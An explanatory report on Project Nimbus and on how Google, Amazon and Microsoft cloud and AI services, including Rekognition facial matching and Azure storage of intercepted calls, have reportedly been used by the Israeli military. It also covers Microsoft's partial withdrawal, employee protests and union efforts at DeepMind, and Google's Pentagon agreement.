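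The IDF replied that it had not moved classified information or attack systems from its internal cloud to the public ones. That is compatible with much of the report, since raw surveillance data can sit on AWS while the targeting applications stay on the internal cloud. The reply also does not rule out bringing commercial technology into the military's own systems. Assaf Navot, a former senior officer who heads Comm-IT's defence division, said the challenge was to bring the "brain" of the cloud companies, such as their AI services, into the military's closed networks. The investigation's example is a Microsoft product that runs on a customer's own disconnected servers. Models exported from AutoML could also run on such servers, but no source reports that the military has run them this way.

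### Google's dealings with the military

In January 2025, The Washington Post reported on internal Google documents. According to The Jerusalem Post, an employee in Google's cloud division expedited the Defense Ministry's requests for more access to the company's AI in the first weeks of the war. The ministry wanted to expand its use of Vertex, a platform on which customers train and run AI models. In November 2024, an employee was still pressing for the IDF to get access to Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, which can power an assistant that processes documents and audio.

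Google's staff hurried because they feared losing the business to Amazon. Ynet's *This is how Google changed the battlefield in Gaza* says the ministry threatened to switch. The Verge, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Worked Directly With Israel's Military On AI Tools*, instead attributes a warning to a Google employee. Either way, competition between the two Nimbus companies gave Israel leverage over both.

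The documents show what the military asked to buy but not how it planned to use the tools, so they don't support the claim in Ynet's headline that Google "changed the battlefield." Ynet treats the requests as part of Nimbus, which is likely, but neither Ynet nor The Jerusalem Post mentions a document that names the contract. The requests contradict Google's earlier claim to its employees and the public, reported by The Verge, that it worked only with civilian ministries. Because the purpose of the requests is unknown, they don't disprove Google's standard statement that Nimbus is "not directed at" weapons or intelligence work.

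A former Google employee gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) evidence that the company's AI had been used on what appeared to be military footage, in a whistleblower complaint that The Washington Post reported on 1 February 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, Google's cloud support staff received a request in 2024 from an IDF email address. The customer's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the complaint describes as an IDF contractor. The customer was using Gemini to analyse aerial footage and had noticed a bug that sometimes made it fail to identify drones, soldiers and other objects. Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and the problem went away after several messages.

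The whistleblower alleged that this help broke the AI Principles Google had at the time, and that Google had therefore misled investors and regulators. The whistleblower also claimed in the complaint that the footage came from operations in Gaza, but gave no specific evidence. Anyone can file an SEC complaint, and filing one does not automatically start an investigation.

Google did not dispute that the exchange took place. A spokesperson said that support staff had answered a general question, as they would for any customer, and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, which made "any meaningful usage of AI impossible". That last claim is too strong. Google's video-analysis service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute, so $200 would buy nearly 39 hours of footage in a month. Google prices Gemini differently,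 so this is only a rough guide. Still, a small bill is consistent with a real trial, though hard to reconcile with continuous analysis of drone surveillance.

The support request is fairly good evidence that someone working with the IDF tried Gemini on aerial footage, but weak evidence that it was used in combat. The Jerusalem Post did not report whether the customer had access through Nimbus. The whistleblower alleged that a second Google employee, copied on the request, worked on the IDF's cloud account, but that account could fall under Nimbus or another contract.

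### The 3.5 million photographs

Amazon's image-analysis service, Rekognition, can match faces, which Google's Vision cannot. It converts each face into a list of numbers that represents its features and stores the lists in a searchable collection. When the customer submits a new photograph, Rekognition compares it with the collection and returns the closest matches, each with a similarity score. The customer sets the minimum score for a match. With a lower minimum, the customer finds more of the people they are looking for, but Rekognition also flags more strangers.

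On 16 November 2026 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to AWS for use with Rekognition. Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham based the investigation on leaked documents and interviews with military sources. The photographs went to a data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. The department responsible, called Rolling Stone, keeps a database on millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The database contains personal details, identity-card photographs, and information on relatives, work permits and checkpoint crossings, according to NEWSru.co.il (2026), a Russian-language Israeli news site.

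About 5.5 million Palestinians live in the two territories, so the upload could cover a large part of the population, although some people may appear in more than one photograph. After the invasion, Israeli forces photographed displaced people at checkpoints in Gaza and used facial recognition to look for suspected militants. NEWSru.co.il noted that the reporters could not establish whether the upload included any of those pictures.

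The link to Nimbus is stronger here than in the 2024 reporting. NEWSru.co.il and Hürriyet Daily News say the investigation found that the military had moved large amounts of data, including sensitive intelligence, to AWS under Nimbus. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* includes the photographs in these transfers. None of the three cites a purchase order for Rekognition, but together they make Nimbus the probable route.

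It is unclear whether the system ever went into operation, according to BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short summary of an article in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. According to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, the leaked documents also do not establish what match threshold the military used, whether a person checked the results, or whether Rekognition determined any particular arrest.

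The Jerusalem Post goes further and describes operational use, writing that early in the war the IDF "reportedly used Rekognition" to identify hostages and suspected terrorists. But the same article later calls the project "facial recognition experiments", and the other accounts say that Israel used facial recognition for such purposes without naming Amazon's product. The newspaper may have confused the Rekognition project with the military's wider facial-recognition programme. The evidence supports an upload and an intention to use the service, but not a working system at checkpoints.

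An AWS spokesperson said the company had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud and does not discuss customers without their consent. The spokesperson also called suggestions that Israeli soldiers had worked from Amazon's Tel Aviv offices "wrong and unsubstantiated" and described such visits as routine customer meetings. The IDF said it does not comment on contracts or services related to operational needs.

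Amazon's answer about visibility does not address the most damaging allegation. *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), published by the left-wing news site Truthout, reports that the leaked documents indicate the military told Amazon it was uploading the images for facial recognition. If so, the company did not need to inspect the data to learn its purpose. The accounts do not reveal who at Amazon received that information or whether anyone checked the project against the company's rules.

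### Google Photos, Lavender and the Gospel

In March 2024 The New York Times reported that Israeli forces in Gaza were identifying Palestinians with facial-recognition software from the Israeli company Corsight and with Google Photos. People often cite this report as evidence about Nimbus, but Google Photos is a different product. An Israeli official said that Google Photos worked better than the alternatives and had helped to compile a "hit list" of people suspected of taking part in the 7 October attack. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy West Point, notes that the newspaper attributed the programme to Unit 8200.

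This is evidence of operational use and of harm. The system sometimes flagged civilians as wanted militants. Soldiers arrested and beat the poet Mosab Abu Toha after facial recognition picked him out, then released him without charge and told him it had been a mistake. But Google Photos is a free consumer app that anyone can use without a government contract, so cancelling Nimbus would not end the military's access to it.

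Google told The Intercept that the app groups similar faces so users can label them, and "does not provide identities for unknown people". That is accurate, but a user who has a labelled photograph of a wanted person can use the app to find the same face in other pictures. Google declined to explain how this fitted with its rule against using the app to cause people serious and immediate harm.

The connection between Nimbus and Israel's best-known AI targeting systems is weaker still. Lavender processed information on most of Gaza's residents and listed up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, according to an April 2024 investigation by +972 and Local Call. Intelligence officers told the two outlets that commanders allowed strikes on low-ranking suspects even when they expected 15 to 20 civilians to die. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) analyses intercepted communications, satellite images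 and other intelligence to suggest targets such as tunnels and rocket-launch sites. The IDF says such tools have made its targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

No available source shows that Lavender or the Gospel runs on Nimbus, or that Google or Amazon helped build either one. +972, which revealed Lavender, said in its August 2024 report that it could not confirm whether any civilian company had helped develop that system. Ynet describes the Gospel in the middle of its article on Google's documents, which could suggest a connection, but it presents no evidence of one.

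The closest reported link between an American cloud and the targeting systems involves Microsoft's Azure, which is not part of Nimbus. The Associated Press found that the military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process surveillance material, which it could then cross-check with its in-house targeting systems, as Fortune reported. Intelligence stored on AWS could in principle feed Lavender or the Gospel in the same way, but the sources who told +972 about the AWS system described officers looking up extra information before a strike, not software choosing the target.

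## Protests and company decisions from 2024 to 2026

Microsoft is the only one of the three cloud providers known to have withdrawn services from the Israeli military. It did so in September 2025, about 17 months after Google's dismissals, and had supplied those services under contracts separate from Nimbus. Google and Amazon have kept the Nimbus contract. Google has also dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons and signed a new agreement with the Pentagon.

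### Protests and a first review at Microsoft

Microsoft workers lead No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign for the company to end all its ties with the Israeli military. In spring 2025 its supporters disrupted Microsoft's 50th-anniversary livestream and its annual developer conference, Build, where protesters interrupted a speech by chief executive Satya Nadella. In August protesters broke into the office of Microsoft president Brad Smith. The company fired two employees afterwards, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. By late September it had fired five over the protests, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*.

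Microsoft (2025) had already said that May that concerns from employees and the public had led it to conduct an internal review and hire an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the terms of service. Microsoft confirmed that it sold the ministry cloud and AI services, including translation, and that it had given the government limited emergency help after 7 October 2023 to find hostages.

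The statement also listed two things the reviewers could not check because Microsoft cannot see them: what customers do with its software on their own servers, and what the ministry does on clouds run by other companies, which would include Nimbus. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a research group, later concluded in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that the review had cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least".

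### The stored phone calls and what Microsoft cut

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store intercepted phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The project began after Nadella met the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, in 2021. The system recorded millions of calls a day, which officers could play back and analyse. Sources in the unit said that "a million calls an hour" had become its internal mantra. The system stored up to 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre, according to a Guardian article reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

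Intelligence sources told The Guardian that officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes in Gaza. In a joint letter to Microsoft, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups also cited reports that the authorities had used the material to blackmail and detain people in the West Bank. Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store.

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Six weeks later Smith announced the result to employees in a memo, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). The investigators had found evidence that supported "elements" of the reporting, including the Israeli Ministry of Defense's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions held by a unit in the ministry, including their cloud storage and AI services.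 Smith did not name the unit, but sources told The Guardian that it was Unit 8200 and that Microsoft had told Israeli officials the unit had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

Most of Microsoft's relationship with the ministry continued. Smith wrote that the decision did not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel, and the ministry kept its licences for Windows and Office. The military also had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of those, the agency reported in SecurityWeek.

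The withdrawal may have had little effect on the surveillance. An anonymous Israeli security official told the Associated Press that it would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the IDF. The official had an obvious reason to play down the effect, but other accounts also suggest it was small. Ynetnews' *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* noted that the unit had reportedly removed its data before Microsoft acted. The Guardian's sources dated the transfer to early August, within days of the first article.

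Intelligence sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the calls to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the IDF answered The Guardian's questions about this, and no source confirms that the calls were moved there. The reported Rekognition upload took place in early 2024, too early to show whether they were. If the plan went ahead, Amazon reportedly has less freedom to stop the surveillance than the previous host had.

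### Why Microsoft could act, and what made it do so

Microsoft had lost the Nimbus tender, so it dealt with the Ministry of Defense on its ordinary terms. It described "a standard commercial relationship" in which the ministry had to follow the same acceptable use policy as any other customer. The disputed data was also stored in Europe, which Globes blamed on negligence by Israeli officials. Globes wrote that the foreign storage and standard contract had made it easy for Microsoft to pull out unilaterally. Under Nimbus, by contrast, the data is supposed to be stored in Israel, and the companies reportedly may not suspend service.

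The European servers gave Microsoft a motive as well as an opportunity, because EU privacy law applied to them. IHRB calls this a material risk that alarmed the company.

Press reporting appears to have been the immediate cause of Microsoft's withdrawal. Months of staff protest had led to a review that found nothing wrong, but a detailed investigation by The Guardian led to the withdrawal within about seven weeks. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting and said the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access without opening a customer's files. The Guardian described the decision as a direct result of its investigation, though it is not a neutral judge of its own influence.

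Staff pressure still mattered. It had forced Microsoft to state publicly in May that the ministry was following the rules, which made the August report harder to ignore. The Guardian's evidence also included leaked Microsoft documents, although it is not known who leaked them. Smith announced the decision in a message to employees, telling them "I know many of you care about this topic". Most plausibly, the protests made the issue damaging for Microsoft, and the reporting supplied the facts it needed to act.

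In 2026, investigators from Microsoft's headquarters visited Microsoft Israel to find out whether its managers had been open about how the ministry used Azure. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May, as did several managers in its governance department, and Microsoft temporarily put the office under its French subsidiary. Globes reported this, citing unnamed sources. Microsoft announced Haimovich's departure but would not comment further.

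Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* says that Covington finished its work without changing its findings. Microsoft then promised stricter checks before signing deals with security agencies, policy reviews when political conditions change, and an anonymous reporting channel for staff. But the investigators had used only Microsoft's business records. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) pointed out that they never examined the stored data, so they could not establish what it contained or how the military had used it.

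The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026. Globes reported that both sides wanted to renew it on a smaller scale, and that military computing units had already moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Google and Amazon.

### Google's AI Principles and the Pentagon agreement

In February 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles the pledge it made after Project Maven not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The revised principles still commit the company to human oversight, due diligence and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but they no longer rule out any category of use. An employee who objects to a military project must now argue that Google has managed its risks badly, which is much harder to prove than a breach of a ban.

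In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The agreement says the models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that Google must remove any of the models' safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants.

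The agreement is separate from Nimbus, but both reportedly leave the customer limited mainly by its own law and give Google little power to impose stricter limits.

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, opposing the deal. By early May about 1,000 had signed, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Several rivals, including OpenAI and xAI, had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. Google could therefore point to a real penalty for refusing, which it had not faced over Maven in 2018.

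Private lobbying failed too. In the essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes sending a proposal on the issue to Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who did nothing with it before Google signed its deal with the Pentagon. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign. The researcher thinks the effort may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, but resigned when the deal went through.

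### Liguori's resignation and the union at DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, traces her activism to her return from maternity leave in August 2025. Liguori wrote to her immediate colleagues to ask how a team devoted to "AI for good" could fail to mention Nimbus. A senior manager refused her request to discuss the contract at a team meeting. She then shared news articles about Nimbus on internal channels. She said moderators deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against "aggressive language".

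The DeepMind engineer stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October 2026. She objected to Google's military work for both the United States and Israel, although the headline of Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, mentions only the American deal. In her resignation letter she urged colleagues to "stay human" and said she no longer believed that the technology would do more good than harm. The BBC spoke to several other workers who had recently left DeepMind or disagreed with Google's military policy, as reported in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

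Liguori's departure produced one concession. DeepMind's employment contracts contain a non-disparagement clause that forbids staff from ever criticising the company, and she broke it by speaking to reporters. Other employees also challenged the clause, warning that it could silence people who knew of dangers from AI. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce it against people who criticise Google after leaving. Google also said it would ease the terms for new employees, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). A promise not to enforce the clause is weaker than deleting it, because a later management could change its mind. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that by December Google was considering amending existing contracts too. The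 concession makes it safer to speak about Google's military contracts but does not change those contracts.

Another DeepMind engineer is suing Google. He left flyers around the London offices that read "Google provides military AI to forces committing genocide", and urged colleagues to unionise. He also helped organise a petition to restore the old weapons ban, according to *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) by Foxglove, a campaign group that supports legal action by tech workers. The engineer says that Google unlawfully dismissed him in September 2025 for whistleblowing and for his belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. Google concluded from meetings with a manager that he had resigned, which he denies. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre noted that Google disputes his account.

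Organised labour may give DeepMind's staff more influence than petitions have. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) said that 98% of its voting members at DeepMind supported seeking recognition, a figure that does not measure opinion among other staff. The CWU and a second union, Unite, wanted Google to end the Israeli and US militaries' use of its AI and to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, the UK's public conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

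After the talks failed, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which handles recognition disputes, on 12 November to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 employees would qualify, according to WIRED's report as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), while Steinhorn gives 1,200. A CWU officer accused management of treating the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides. The vote had not taken place by the start of December.

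Winning union recognition would not by itself give staff a say over Nimbus. Google argues that the unions could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts employees work on. UK law largely supports Google, because statutory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays, and anything further needs the employer's consent. The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, and their best leverage is probably that they are hard to replace. Liguori said that AI companies "cannot afford strikes", but that a strike was not close.

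### Protests against Amazon

Amazon has faced fewer visible employee protests than Google, although more Amazon employees than Google employees signed the 2021 open letter against Nimbus. Globes reported in October 2025 that both companies had fired employees for breaking rules against involvement in controversial politics after they publicly opposed Israel and the companies' contracts with it. The article does not name anyone at Amazon or give the number of employees fired.

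In July 2026 protesters interrupted Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva. One held up a banner on the stage reading "No tech for apartheid", and another asked Vogels how he slept at night. Security guards removed them as one shouted for Amazon to cancel Nimbus. Anadolu Agency's Turkish report, *İsrail'e yapay zeka desteği sağlamakla suçlanan Amazon yöneticisinin sunumu protesto edildi*, is based on a video from the movement to boycott Israel. It describes the protesters as supporters of Palestine and does not identify them as Amazon employees.

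One protester said the military used Nimbus technology in Lavender and in Where's Daddy?, a related system that reportedly alerts officers when a suspect returns home. The available evidence does not establish that either system used Nimbus technology.

### Investors and rights groups

Investors also put pressure on Microsoft. Before Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2025, Norway's sovereign wealth fund said it would vote on a shareholder proposal calling for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights concerns. The proposal did not name Israel. Globes reported that Microsoft's Israeli contracts came up at the meeting, and that Amnesty International and other groups had stressed that some of the servers were in Europe.

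Shareholders have less power at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes through special shares that carry ten votes each. Other investors can embarrass management with a proposal, but they cannot pass one that the founders oppose.

Google and Amazon both say that the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights inform their work. In 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, called on them to explain how they were meeting those standards in Gaza, and it wrote to both companies late that year. EFF held that companies must not knowingly provide services designed for abuse, or deliberately avoid finding out how customers use their technology. It did not argue that a company is liable whenever someone misuses a general-purpose product.

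In April 2026, EFF said that Amazon had ignored the original letter and the follow-ups. It said Google had repeatedly promised to answer, but more than a year and a half later EFF had seen no meaningful action. EFF acknowledged that conclusive public evidence of misuse had not emerged for every company, but called waiting for such proof "willful blindness".

It asked both companies to publish an independent human rights assessment of Nimbus, explain how they enforce their AI rules in government contracts, and promise to suspend services where there is a credible risk of serious harm. The companies could probably meet much of the first two requests if Israel allowed them to disclose enough, but a promise to suspend services would conflict with the reported terms of the contract.

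### Israel's case for suppliers who cannot withdraw

Israeli commentators took Microsoft's decision as proof that the restrictive terms of Nimbus were necessary. Globes wrote that Microsoft "quickly buckles to pressures", and that Israel needed its own "sovereign cloud" to protect it from arbitrary decisions by foreign companies. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, called the episode a "warning shot". It imagined AWS suspending image-recognition services during a military crisis, or Google's app store blocking the app that warns civilians of incoming rockets, and said the same reasoning could be applied to Nimbus.

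The argument is strongest for services such as rocket alerts, where a sudden withdrawal could kill civilians. No state would want a foreign company's managers, or the activists who lobby them, to decide whether its warning system works. An analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on security law, raised the related concern that companies able to shut down a state's surveillance programme have acquired a power that governments normally hold, and need to use it responsibly.

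Microsoft disabled selected subscriptions linked to mass surveillance, but it did not cut off a warning system, and it continued its cybersecurity work. A contract could similarly protect essential civilian services while letting a provider stop specific abuses. Israel would probably object that the company would then decide what counts as an abuse, but an independent arbitrator could decide instead. The reported Nimbus terms do not distinguish between essential services and abuses, so they protect the storage of intercepted calls as firmly as a hospital's records.
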